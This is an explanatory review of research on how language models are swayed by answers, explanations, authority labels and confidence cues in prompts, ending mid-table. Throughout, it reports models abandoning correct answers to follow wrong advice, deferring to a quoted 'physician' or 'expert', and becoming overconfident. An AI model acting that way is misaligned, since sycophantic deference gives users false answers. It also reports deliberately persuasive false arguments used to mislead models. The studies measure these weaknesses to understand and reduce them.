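# How susceptible language models are to influence from explanations in prompts

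## What did Anagnostidis and Bulian test, and how strongly were models swayed?

A large language model answers from the text in its prompt, which often includes an answer someone else has proposed, sometimes with reasons. Researchers who study susceptibility to influence ask how often a model adopts such an answer, and whether it adopts right answers more readily than wrong ones. They usually ask the model the same question with and without the advice and compare the results.

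In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on 300 multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly in each of seven screening trials. Without advice, the model missed about 1% of them. Ni then put a short note before each question, with the name of a wrong option and a paragraph supporting it that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had written to be as persuasive as possible. The error rate rose to 67%, and nearly all of the wrong answers were the option named in the note.

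Prompts of this kind are common. Retrieval-augmented generation systems look up documents before answering and paste what they find into the prompt, including any mistakes. Models that work in groups send each other their conclusions. Automated grading, where one model assesses another's output, has the same weakness. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), an audit of such grading, reports that a score for endorsing falsehoods on TruthfulQA (questions built around popular misconceptions) rose from 0.142 when no peer answers were shown to 0.326 when every peer was wrong.

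### The experiment

In *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?* (August 2024), Anagnostidis and Bulian, from ETH Zürich and Google DeepMind, measured how much explanations in prompts influence language models across a wide range of questions. They called the model that answers the question the *judge* and the model whose advice appears in the judge's prompt the *advocate*. A judge in this sense doesn't have to be grading anyone's work.

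They took 1,513 questions from eight public datasets, with at most 200 from each. Four of the datasets test common sense (PIQA, SIQA, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA). WikiQA and GPQA test knowledge of the world, and GPQA is very hard, with questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. QuALITY and BoolQ test reading comprehension. They chose this range because they expected a judge to resist influence on easy questions and to be swayed where it probably did not know the answer.

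The judges were three open models: Llama-2-70b, Mixtral and Falcon-40b. All three are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Each judge first answered every question with no advice in the prompt, and this was its *unbiased answer*. The judges did not write out any reasoning. Anagnostidis and Bulian fixed the form of the reply, read the probability the model gave each option letter, and counted the most probable letter as the answer. They also shuffled the options, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

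Next, for every option of every question, the researchers told a Llama 2 advocate that the option was correct and asked it to explain briefly why. A question with four options therefore produced four pieces of advice, one right and three wrong, all in the same assured tone. For three datasets, the advocate also received background material: the expert's explanation (GPQA), part of the article (QuALITY), or the passage behind the question (BoolQ). The judge did not see this material directly. The advocate therefore had more information than the judge, which made relying on its advice reasonable, at least when it argued for the right option.

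The explanations varied in quality. One BoolQ question asks whether ethanol takes more energy to make than it produces. When the advocate had to defend the answer "False", it wrote that production needs more energy than the fuel releases, which is an argument for "True". The researchers asked a Llama 2 assistant whether each explanation promoted its intended answer, and the assistant judged that all of them did. This check did not test whether the arguments were coherent.

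Finally, each judge answered again with one piece of advice in the prompt. The advice either named only an answer or also included the explanation. Further runs varied the advocate's stated identity and confidence, or tested prompts meant to weaken the effect.

The missing reasoning step may limit how far the results apply to current models, many of which write at length before they answer. But it probably does not fully explain why the models were swayed, since Ni still got the 67% after asking Qwen3.5-27B for two to four sentences of reasoning before each answer.

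### What the influence score measures

*Influence*, in the 2024 paper, is the share of cases in which the judge picks the answer that the advocate recommends. Take *n* questions, where question *x<sub>i</sub>* has *k<sub>i</sub>* options. Write *ŷ<sub>ij</sub>* for the option that the advocate recommends in its *j*-th piece of advice, and *e<sub>ij</sub>* for the text of that advice. Then

$$\text{Influence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j=1}^{k_i}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_{ij}=\arg\max_{y}\,LLM_J(y\mid x_i,e_{ij})\right]$$

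The bracket equals 1 if the judge's most probable answer, given the question and the advice, is the recommended one, and 0 otherwise. The formula that Anagnostidis and Bulian print lacks the factor 1/*k<sub>i</sub>*, so under it a four-option question could score as high as 4. Their reported scores are all below 1, so they must be averages over the options.

A judge that ignores all advice would score 1/*k* rather than zero, where *k* is the number of pieces of advice for each question. The paper does not give this baseline, but it follows from the fact that exactly one of the *k* pieces recommends the answer the judge would have given anyway. Suppose there are four options and the judge is right 80% of the time. Correct advice matches the judge's answer in 80% of cases, for a score of 0.80. Wrong advice can match only on the 20% of questions that the judge gets wrong, and there only one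 of the three wrong options fits, so the score is 0.20 / 3, or about 0.067. The average over one correct and three wrong pieces of advice is (0.80 + 3 × 0.067) / 4 = 0.25.

A score of 0.80 under correct advice may therefore mean that the advice had no effect. The floor also varies by dataset. It is 0.50 for the yes/no questions of BoolQ, 0.25 for GPQA, and 0.20 for the five-option questions of CommonsenseQA, so equal scores on two datasets can reflect quite different amounts of persuasion.

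By the same arithmetic, a judge that scores *S* on questions with *k* options must have switched to the advocate's answer in at least (*S* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*) of the cases where the advice contradicted its unbiased answer. A score of 0.70 means it switched in at least 60% of those cases on four-option questions and at least 40% on yes/no questions.

### High influence, and high confidence with it

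Anagnostidis and Bulian found that all three judges were highly influenced on every dataset, with or without an explanation. With an ordinary prompt and an explanation, the influence scores were 0.865 for Llama 2, 0.885 for Mixtral and 0.845 for Falcon. Even if every question is treated as having only two options, which gives the lowest estimate, the judges followed advice that contradicted them at least 69% of the time.

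Influence was lower on datasets that the judge answered well unaided. The researchers looked most closely at Mixtral, the strongest of the three and the best at telling correct advice from incorrect. On datasets where its unbiased answers were mostly right, Mixtral was slower to follow wrong advice. From this they drew their boldest conclusion, that "sycophancy is largely a function of unbiased accuracy". (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy.)

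Part of the Mixtral pattern comes from how the score is calculated. With four options, a judge that never changes its answer scores 0.20 under wrong advice if it is right 40% of the time, and 0.07 if it is right 80% of the time. Wrong advice would therefore look less influential on the easier dataset even if it had no effect on either. The average over all options avoids this problem because, for a judge that ignores advice, it depends only on the number of options. The researchers report lower influence on easier datasets by that measure too, so the effect is probably real, though smaller than the wrong-advice scores suggest.

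Advice also affected how sure the judges were. A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Llama 2 and Mixtral were overconfident even without advice. Falcon, the weaker model, was much better calibrated on its own, but it became overconfident in both right and wrong answers once the prompt included an advocate's opinion, with or without an explanation. This makes it harder for someone building a system on such a model to catch bad advice by looking for low-confidence answers, because the judge gave few of them after receiving advice.

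### Larger judges, and a result that did not travel

In a separate run, the researchers paired Llama 2 models of three sizes, using each size as both judge and advocate, and averaged the influence scores over the datasets.

| Advocate | 7B judge | 13B judge | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.668 | 0.686 | 0.918 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.682 | 0.697 | 0.928 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.927 |

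A bigger advocate helped a little, by at most 0.044. The size of the judge mattered far more, and almost all of that difference lies between 13B and 70B. (The 0.865 given above for Llama 2 comes from a different table, on prompt wordings. It appears to describe the same pairing of the 70B model with itself, and the paper does not explain the gap, so sizes are comparable only within the table shown here.)

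Anagnostidis and Bulian had expected this, because earlier work had found larger models more sycophantic. They attributed that to the training that makes models agreeable to users, and added that newer training methods might change it. However, the result seems to conflict with their claim about accuracy. The 70B model is the most accurate of the three, so if accuracy protected a judge, it should have had the lowest scores. Both findings can be true only because the claim about accuracy compares datasets for a given judge, while this result compares judges.

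Later evidence does not support the size result as a general rule. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models on questions that each had first answered correctly alone. They then told the model that four other AI assistants had all given the same wrong answer, and counted how often it switched to that answer. This measure has no built-in floor of 1/*k*, because it starts from the unbiased answer. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the switching rate had almost no correlation (0.01) with the number of parameters a model uses at a time, which ranged from 2.4 billion to 70 billion. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), summarizing other studies of models among simulated peers, describes larger scale as reducing conformity. The size result in the Llama 2 table may still hold for Llama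 2, whose three sizes have much more in common than 23 models from 19 families do.

Mixtral was also among the 23 models Hussain and Nielbo tested. It abandoned 59% of its correct MMLU answers when the four assistants gave wrong ones, the second-highest rate in the group. Nine models abandoned fewer than 10%, including a later Falcon model, Falcon-H1-34B, at 2.6%. A model's age doesn't reliably predict its resistance either, since the steadiest model, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat at 1.8%, dates from 2024.

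### Does accuracy protect a judge?

Hussain and Nielbo's results mostly support the 2024 claim about accuracy. Models with higher unaided accuracy on MMLU switched less (a correlation of −0.64). The correlation was much stronger across MMLU's 57 subjects (−0.92), with wrong peers moving models less in subjects that models generally know well. Lucky guesses could explain some of this, because a weak model's correct answers include more guesses, which are easy to dislodge. But when Hussain and Nielbo kept only answers that had already survived one wrong peer, the correlation across models was still −0.62. It shrank to −0.17 on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts and offers no answer options. Ni's opening case also limits the claim, since Qwen3.5-27B almost never missed the questions in that case on its own.

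Anagnostidis and Bulian also reported that models are harder to influence when they are highly confident in their unbiased answer. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) found something close to the opposite in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*. They gave seven open-weight models three tasks with two possible labels each: deciding whether a statement is positive or negative, whether the answer to a commonsense question is yes or no, and whether a remark is sarcastic. Every model labelled every text ten times and explained its choices. When two models disagreed, the judge saw its own label and explanation next to the other model's, and chose again. The score is the rise in the probability of the other model's label, so 0 means no movement and 1 means a complete reversal. Most pairings scored above 0.5.

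The team measured certainty as the share of texts that a model labelled the same way all ten times. Susceptibility tended to rise with certainty, with a correlation of 0.61. That figure seems to rest on only twelve points (four large models on three tasks), so its exact size is not very reliable. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, was almost perfectly consistent on sarcasm (99.95% in the paper's text, about 98% in its table of labels), yet its susceptibility was 0.89.

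This kind of consistency is weak evidence that a model is right. Gemma 3 27B gave the same single label to 91.6% of the sarcasm texts in all ten runs, but neither label was correct for more than 54% of the texts, so at least 37% of its labels were wrong in every run. A model can answer consistently because it knows the answer, or because it favours one label when the text contains little evidence. It has a good reason to resist a peer that disagrees only in the first case. The overconfidence of Llama 2 and Mixtral in 2024 was an early sign of this gap between consistency and accuracy.

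The correlation of 0.61 counts against the claim that certainty protects a model, but barely affects the claim that accuracy does. Another result in the paper does count against the accuracy claim. Averaging the supplement's scores for the four large judges, each paired with models other than itself, gives 0.49 for sarcasm, 0.58 for commonsense and 0.67 for sentiment, which Laustsen and colleagues regard as the easy task. These averages conflict with their statement that shifts were larger on harder tasks, which would have supported the accuracy claim. Three tasks and four judges are too few to settle the matter. Hussain and Nielbo's results across 57 subjects are better evidence, and they suggest that accuracy gives real but partial protection.

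Influence scores varied about twice as much with the judge, the model receiving the advice, as with the model giving it (standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10). The Llama 2 table from 2024 showed a similar pattern. Judges also responded differently to explanations. When Laustsen and colleagues removed both sides' explanations from the sarcasm task, the influence score fell from 0.53 to 0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B but rose from 0.13 to 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

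## Does an explanation make a wrong answer more persuasive?

The 2024 paper also contains conflicting evidence about explanations. Anagnostidis and Bulian write in their abstract that explanations sway models "irrespective of the quality of the explanation". Further on, they report with some surprise that adding an explanation made advice less influential, and suggest that models may notice flawed reasoning when they can see it. With an ordinary prompt, the influence scores were:

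| Judge | Bare answer | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.938 | 0.865 | −0.073 |
| Mixtral | 0.922 | 0.885 | −0.037 |
| Falcon | 0.797 | 0.845 | +0.048 |

Each score averages over right and wrong advice, so the drop for Llama 2 could mean that it rejected bad arguments or that it followed all advice a little less. The scores also don't compare good arguments with bad ones. The researchers sorted explanations by whether they recommended the right answer, but a right answer can come with a bad argument. For example, the ethanol advocate was meant to defend the correct option but argued against it. The paper supports the claim that influence stayed high even when the recommended answer was wrong, which is weaker than the claim in its abstract.

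An extra test in the appendix counts against the abstract, because it shows that the quality of an argument matters when the argument is bad enough. Anagnostidis and Bulian took GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and gave each problem three random numbers between 1 and 1,000 as wrong options. A Llama 2 70B advocate then argued for these numbers, and a Llama 2 70B judge answered. The judge picked the recommended wrong number 98% of the time when the advice came without an explanation, and 16% of the time when it came with one.

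The 16% may mean that the explained advice had no influence on the judge. A judge that ignored wrong advice on four-option questions, got 52% of them right by itself, and spread its errors evenly over the wrong options would pick the advised answer (1 − 0.52) / 3 = 16% of the time. The paper doesn't give the judge's unaided accuracy on these problems. The explanations may also have helped the judge. It had no room to work anything out, so an advocate that set out the steps of a calculation may have helped it reach the right answer, even while giving the wrong total. The paper prints no explanations from this test, so this is only a guess.

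### Arguments that models actually produced

Random numbers are an extreme case, and wrong advice more often comes from a model that has made an ordinary mistake and can give reasons for it. Kim and Khashabi (2025) used such mistakes in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They gave multiple-choice questions from five datasets to eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and had each model reason before answering. When two models disagreed, the researchers sent one model's reasoning to the other in a follow-up message, as if a user had written it. In about half of these pairs, the model that received the message had answered correctly. In the rest, the model whose reasoning was sent had the correct answer.

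The message contained the other model's answer alone, with about half of its reasoning, or with all of its reasoning. The table gives the share of cases in which the judge adopted the other model's answer, averaged over the eight models.

| Message | All cases | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Half the reasoning | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.9% |
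| All the reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |

Every model was more persuaded when it saw more of the reasoning, with one trivial exception. GPT-4.1 abandoned 10.1% of its correct answers when shown a bare answer and 9.6% when shown half the reasoning. The reasoning helped wrong answers almost as much as right ones, raising adoption by about 29 points for wrong answers and about 35 for right ones.

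Ni found the same effect in both directions on questions that Qwen3.5-27B answers correctly only sometimes. A bare wrong answer from "another participant" left the model wrong on 27.6% of the questions it had first got right, and a false argument raised this to 40.2%. Of the questions it had first got wrong, the model corrected 80.2% after seeing a bare correct answer, and a true explanation raised this to 95.0%.

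Longer messages might persuade through length alone, so Kim and Khashabi also checked quality. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash score both arguments in 319 of the full-reasoning pairs, giving each up to 25 points for qualities such as clarity, logic and evidence. On average, the challenger's argument scored 0.89 points higher than the judge's own when the judge changed its answer, and 2.58 points lower when the judge kept it.

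The gap of about 3.5 points is too large to be chance, but it is only half a standard deviation, so many weaker arguments succeeded and many stronger ones failed. The marker also saw the question, so it may have given higher marks to arguments that reached the right answer, which the judges accepted more often anyway. Better arguments probably persuade more, but this check can't separate the effect of an argument's quality from the effect of its being correct.

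Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, came closer to changing only the argument. They assembled 20 probability problems on which intuition tends to mislead, and disguised the well-known ones so that models would not recognise them. Eight recent models, including ChatGPT 5.4, each answered with and without explicit reasoning, which made 16 configurations. Unaided accuracy averaged 0.59. The researchers then added a wrong suggestion after the problem, beginning "My take", and measured how much of its accuracy each configuration lost:

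- With a bare wrong answer, chosen to match a typical human error, the average loss was 11%.
- With the same answer and a fallacious justification that the researchers had written themselves, it was 7%.
- With a wrong solution that one of the tested models had produced when it answered the problem unaided, it was 34%.

The fall from 11% to 7% resembles the 2024 result, since a contrived justification seems to have weakened the advice. But the fall is small. On 20 problems, for a model with an accuracy of 0.59, 4% of that accuracy is about half a problem. The rise from 7% to 34% is about three problems, and Avena and colleagues report that no configuration was immune. Explicit reasoning gave no clear protection.

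Part of the 34% may be due to the wrong answer itself rather than the argument for it. A solution taken from a model contains that model's wrong answer, which may differ from the one the researchers had chosen. They took the solution from the best-performing model that had failed the problem, so its answer may often have been a mistake that other models were already close to making. The researchers did not test that answer without its justification, which would have shown whether the answer alone had an effect.

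### How much a bare answer does

The results of these comparisons depend on the baseline, and the effect of a bare answer varies enormously with its wording. In their answer-only message, Kim and Khashabi asked the model to "assess the following reasoning" but supplied only a letter. A model could reasonably treat this as an empty argument. They also told the model to take its earlier analysis into account.

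Kim and Khashabi also tried casual remarks without these instructions. "The answer should be C" contains no more reasoning than the answer-only message, yet the judges adopted the answer in 84.5% of cases, and in 75.7% of cases where they had first been right. "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" reached 53.8%. The full reasoning therefore scored 32 points higher than the answer-only message and 2 points higher than "Are you sure?", but 28 points lower than "The answer should be C". Kim and Khashabi attribute this to the casual, assertive style, but the remarks also lack the instruction to weigh the new answer against the old one. They did not test the full reasoning in a casual message, so there is no fair comparison between casual remarks with and without reasoning.

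Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, looked at bare answers more systematically. Tran separated what a follow-up message does (ask again, agree or object) from its "answer payload", meaning the answer that the message names. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, first answered 200 trivia questions with no options to choose from. The accuracies that Tran reports imply that it got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then sent different follow-ups to the same first answers:

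| Follow-up message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers fixed (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 5 | 0 |
| Objects, names no answer | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |
| Objects and names the right answer | 15 | 65 |

(Some right answers seem to disappear even after the user names the right answer. Most of these losses come from the automatic scoring.)

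Tran concludes that naming an answer sways the model and objecting to its first answer does not. This holds when the first answer is wrong, since naming the right answer corrected errors about as often with or without an objection. It is less convincing when the first answer is right. An objection that named no alternative made the model abandon 71 right answers, almost as many as a plainly stated wrong answer did, and two ways of naming a wrong answer made it abandon 77 and 30. A named answer gives the model an alternative to adopt, but whether it abandons its first answer depends heavily on the phrasing. Tran tested no explanations and mostly used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

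Another test by Tran suggests how relevant text affects models when it names no answer. Tran took questions that four models had still answered wrongly when asked a second time, and showed the models one sentence from a document about each question. Sentences that contained the right answer fixed 67% to 76% of the errors, while sentences without it fixed 2% to 12%, so much of the evidence's value came from naming the answer. When models that had been right were shown sentences without the answer, their accuracy fell from 100% to between 30% and 78%, depending on the model.

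The 2024 scores are just as sensitive to wording. Anagnostidis and Bulian tested each of their three judges with 16 combinations of instructions and worked examples, most of them meant to weaken influence. Across the resulting 48 comparisons, explained advice had more influence in 23, bare advice had more in 22, and three were ties. Two of the three judges followed bare advice more with the ordinary prompt, but that pattern does not hold reliably across prompts.

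All three judges' scores varied more across the 16 prompts for bare advice than for explained advice. Llama 2's scores, for example, ranged from 0.623 to 0.962 for bare advice and from 0.760 to 0.959 for explained advice. When the researchers told Mixtral to be very critical of added opinions, its score fell from 0.922 to 0.725 for bare advice, but only from 0.885 to 0.860 for explained advice. Adding an explanation had lowered Mixtral's score by 0.037 before this instruction, but raised it by 0.135 afterward. The quality of the arguments can't account for this reversal, because the researchers produced the explanations in the same way throughout.

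### Where the advice sits in the prompt

In Anagnostidis and Bulian's published prompts, the advice came after the question, the options and the instruction to reply with a letter, directly before the fixed opening of the judge's reply, "The right answer is the letter". A bare answer therefore came right before the reply, while an explanation often named the answer at the start and then continued for several sentences. The researchers also introduced a bare answer as the advocate's "opinion", and an explanation as something "to help you with your answer".

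Ni tested whether a paragraph's position matters by putting it in three different places in an otherwise fixed prompt: at the end of the system message (the standing instructions before the user's text), directly before the question, or between the options and the request for an answer. This experiment produced the 67% error rate described earlier. The error rates below are averages over two speakers and two degrees of certainty.

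| Advice | End of system message | Before the question | After the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare wrong answer | 10.9% | 14.3% | 21.7% |
| Wrong answer with false argument | 61.7% | 67.2% | 40.4% |
| Added by the argument | 50.8 points | 52.9 points | 18.7 points |

A false argument caused the most errors when it came early in the prompt, whereas a bare wrong answer caused the most when it came late. The result for arguments is firmer. When Ni repeated the test with an independently written prompt, the error rate with a false argument was again much higher when the argument came before the question (61.5%) than after the options (37.4%). The error rate with a bare answer differed little between those positions (12.5% and 15.0%).

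The harm came from what the false argument said about the question, not from the extra words. In the second prompt, Ni replaced the argument with everyday sentences of about the same total length, on subjects such as soup and tomatoes, and the error rate was 4 to 7 points lower than with the bare answer.

Anagnostidis and Bulian put their advice in a late position like the one where an argument added least in Ni's experiment. This could have hidden some of the effect of their explanations. But it can't explain why the effect was negative for Llama 2 and Mixtral, because Ni found the false argument raised the error rate in every position, for every speaker and at both degrees of certainty.

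### Which explanation fits best?

The position of the advice is the weakest of the three candidates. It changes the size of the gap between advice with and without an explanation, but in Ni's experiment it never changed the direction. It also can't explain differences within a study that kept the advice in one place, such as the gap between 7% and 34% that Avena and colleagues found.

The wording around the bare answer best explains why bare advice had the advantage under the ordinary 2024 prompt. Llama 2 and Mixtral already scored above 0.92 with bare advice, so an explanation could add little, and the advantage appeared and disappeared as the instructions changed. The same problem affects the 32-point gain that Kim and Khashabi report for full reasoning. The direction of that gain is believable because half the reasoning also persuaded less than the full reasoning, and both of those messages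 contained an argument. But much of the gain's size comes from an unusually weak bare message.

The plausibility of the argument explains the largest differences. Llama 2's score for explained advice fell from 0.865 on the main datasets to 0.16 on GSM8K. Bare advice swayed the model about as strongly on GSM8K as on the main datasets (0.98 against 0.938), so an unusually weak bare answer can't be the reason for the fall. The main-dataset scores include correct advice and the GSM8K scores do not, but that is unlikely to account for such a large fall. By contrast, Ni's deliberately persuasive false argument raised the error rate by up to 53 points.

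The evidence therefore best fits the view that an explanation makes a wrong answer more persuasive when the explanation is plausible, while the size of the apparent effect depends largely on how the bare answer is worded. Ni's experiment is the cleanest support for this, because the sentence naming the answer was identical with and without the argument. However, it covers only one model and one standard of argument. None of these studies tested arguments of steadily increasing quality for the same wrong answer, with its wording and position fixed.

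The effect also depends on the judge, as Laustsen and colleagues found and Falcon's 2024 scores suggest. The 2024 scores probably understate how persuasive an explanation can be now, because Llama 2 wrote the explanations.

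## Do stated authority and confidence change how far a model follows?

Advice often comes with a sign of who gave it (an authority cue) or how sure they were (a confidence cue). Neither cue explains why an answer is right, but both can be useful evidence that it is, since a professor is right more often than a child.

### The 2024 tests

Anagnostidis and Bulian tested authority by giving the advocate and judge models personas, which could be a six-year-old child, a twelve-year-old, an undergraduate, a PhD student or a university professor. Low-status judges readily followed advocates of every status, while high-status judges followed an advocate more as its status rose. Advocates with the professor persona influenced judges of every status about equally. The researchers call the effect small, and Falcon behaved quite differently from the other two models.

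The effect may look small partly because explained advice already had an influence of at least 0.845, so a more impressive advocate could add at most about 0.16.

The test also changed more than the label, because each persona wrote its own explanation. One question asked what frilled sharks and angler fish are known as. The six-year-old defended the answer "Deep sea animals" by writing that these animals live in a very deep part of the ocean that is hard for people to explore. The professor described extreme pressure and scarce light, and the PhD student added "I can confidently state". The label, vocabulary, level of detail and tone that a judge saw all differed between personas, so we can't tell from the scores which mattered.

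The researchers stated in the prompt how confident the advocate was, then measured the probability that the judge gave to the recommended answer. Mixtral's probabilities only partly reflected the stated confidence. Llama 2 and Falcon also responded somewhat, but remained very confident at every stated level. Advice therefore still influenced the judges when the prompt said it was doubtful. An advocate who is only 25% sure of an answer to a four-option question gives no information, so a well-calibrated judge would ignore the advice.

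### Experts quoted in one line

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) later kept the text fixed by leaving out the explanation. They took exam questions in algebra, law and medicine and added one line in which a person of stated rank named an answer. They tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their clearest case is a small DeepSeek reasoning model, which answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without advice. The table shows how advice changed its accuracy, in percentage points.

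| Who endorsed the answer | Right answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

Most of the harm from wrong advice comes at the last step, from chief resident to physician, although Mammen and colleagues describe the effect as a steady gradient. A chief resident is already a doctor and surely knows far more than a first-year student, yet the model responded much less to that difference than to the one between resident and physician. The prestige of the title seems to have influenced the model more than the knowledge behind it.

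The physician's wrong endorsement also made the model more certain. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the options, fell by 0.26, whereas wrong endorsements from the three lower ranks raised it by 0.11 to 0.13. Accuracy had dropped to under 19%, so most of these more confident answers were wrong.

The comparisons with unaided accuracy are less reliable for some of the other models. On the algebra questions, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 29.5% without advice, and *wrong* advice raised this by 18.5 points when it came from a high schooler and by 11.4 points when it came from a professor. Since wrong advice can't have taught the model algebra, the extra line may have changed how it formatted its answer, which would mean that the unaided score was too low. Comparisons between ranks are more reliable because every rank used the same line. They mostly support the gradient,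 with exceptions such as Gemma 3 12B, which lost more accuracy when the advice came from a third-year law student than when it came from a law clerk. The study also can't show whether reasoning helps, because the researchers read the probability of each answer letter directly, without letting the four reasoning models reason first.

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, found that attributing a wrong answer to an expert strongly influenced larger, newer models. They added a sentence such as "A subject expert chose option X" to 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. For each question, X was the same wrong option whichever source was named. The models replied with only a letter. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that each model abandoned for X. In the last three columns, the prompt attributed X to a source that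 is correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time.

| Model | Expert | Majority | Student | Another AI | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0 | 9.1 | 14.5 | 11.1 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0 | 20.4 | 34.7 | 18.1 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Pooled over the models, wrong advice changed 41.1% of correct answers when it was attributed to an expert and 12.5% when it was attributed to a majority. This is the fairest comparison in the table because the expert and the majority both "chose" an answer, while the student "guessed". The smallest figures mean little, since the researchers did not report how often a model switches to X after an irrelevant sentence. Correct advice also helped more when it came from an expert. Accuracy was 49.2% without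 advice, 73.8% when a majority chose the right option and 84.9% when an expert did.

The reliability columns should be compared with how a judge ought to respond. Suppose a source is right with probability *r* and, when wrong, picks each wrong option equally often. On a question with ten options, the judge should multiply the odds of the option the source names, against any one alternative, by 9*r* / (1 − *r*). This factor is 2.25 for a source that is right 20% of the time, 9 at 50% and 81 at 90%. A judge that takes the stated reliability at face value should therefore switch far more often at 90% than at 20%.

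Gemma and Claude switched answers more often when the source's stated reliability was higher. Qwen3-32B switched about a quarter of the time regardless of the stated reliability, and GPT-5.4 rarely switched at all. GPT-5.4's steadiness may not be a strength, because it answered only 46% of the questions correctly by itself, and a source that really was right 90% of the time would have been a better guide. All four models switched more often when the source was described as "a subject expert" than when it was explicitly described as 90% reliable.

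### Users who claim expertise

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, appear to contradict this. They gave 14 open models about 42,000 short-answer factual questions, with no options to choose from, and added a user's right or wrong opinion in 21 phrasings. Accuracy hardly depended on whether the user wrote "I am an expert in this area" or "I am not an expert in this area", or on whether the user claimed to be evaluating the model or put pressure on it. Within each of these groups of phrasings, average accuracy varied by at most 0.02. Accuracy depended much more on how confident the user sounded, which outside source the user quoted, and whether the opinion was "ours".

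Seo and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found larger authority effects partly because some of their questions had disputable answers. Seo and colleagues' example, "Who is the father of physics?", comes from an illustration in the 2024 paper. But disputable answers can't explain the effects on algebra problems and medical exam questions, which have a single correct answer.

A better explanation is that models respond differently to a quoted expert than to a user who claims to be an expert. Seo and colleagues' results support this explanation. "An expert in this area said the answer is X" was the second most harmful of their 21 phrasings when X was wrong, lowering accuracy by 0.16.

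Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, had already argued along these lines in July, three months before the study by Seo and colleagues. They were replying to Wang and colleagues, who had found that claimed expertise changed sycophancy rates by no more than 4.4%. Joswin and colleagues point to three differences in design:

- Wang and colleagues described levels of competence, such as being able to work independently, whereas Joswin and colleagues used institutional roles such as physician.
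- Wang and colleagues often paired expertise with an unrelated question, such as a machine learning specialist answering a biology question.
- Their users described themselves, and anyone can claim to be an expert. Joswin and colleagues attributed the advice to a third person.

In one test, a wrong hint attributed to a physician cut accuracy on medical questions from roughly 60% to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, 29% for Qwen3 8B and 34% for Gemma 2 9B. The same hint attributed to a first-year student had almost no effect. Having the models write out their reasoning did not reliably help. In one case, Gemma correctly worked out that a diabetic patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, then chose the physician's option, in which it was high.

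Joswin and colleagues didn't run their own prompts with a self-described physician, so their reply is only a hypothesis. The results of Seo and colleagues fit the third difference best. "I am an expert in this area" had little effect even though the claimed expertise matches the subject of the question, so a mismatch can't explain the weak effect. Institutional rank isn't necessary for a strong effect either, because "An expert in this area" had one without naming an institution.

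Not all studies agree on the effect of self-description. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites four studies for the view that certain language or the user's stated role can make models more sycophantic. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which first-person framing increased sycophancy. The first-person result is compatible with those of Seo and colleagues, because "I think" may strongly influence a model even if adding a credential changes little.

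### Advice from another AI, and advice from "us"

Among the outside sources that Seo and colleagues tested, ChatGPT raised accuracy least when its answer was right and did comparatively little harm when it was wrong. In Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment, another AI assistant was the least persuasive of the four named sources for every model except Gemma. Other AI assistants can still mislead a model despite this weak label, since the peers whose wrong answers so often swayed Mixtral in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment were all AI assistants.

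The most harmful phrasing was "We think the answer is X. What do *we* think the answer is?" When X was wrong, average accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.28. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that replies with X has arguably just answered the question, since the user has said what "we" think. They also tested "We think the answer is X. What do *you* think the answer is?" This version can't have lowered accuracy by more than 0.16, because that was the drop from the quoted expert, which had the second-largest effect. Much of the harm therefore came from asking what "we" think rather than from presenting the opinion as shared.

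### Source and tone varied separately

Ni's experiment on the position of advice also varied its source and tone, changing one phrase at a time. The advice was attributed to "another participant", the session organiser, or a named professor of the question's subject. It read either "The answer is B" or "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure". The table shows Qwen3.5-27B's error rates in percent after wrong advice, averaged over the three positions.

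| Source | Bare, hedged | Bare, assertive | With false argument, hedged | With false argument, assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
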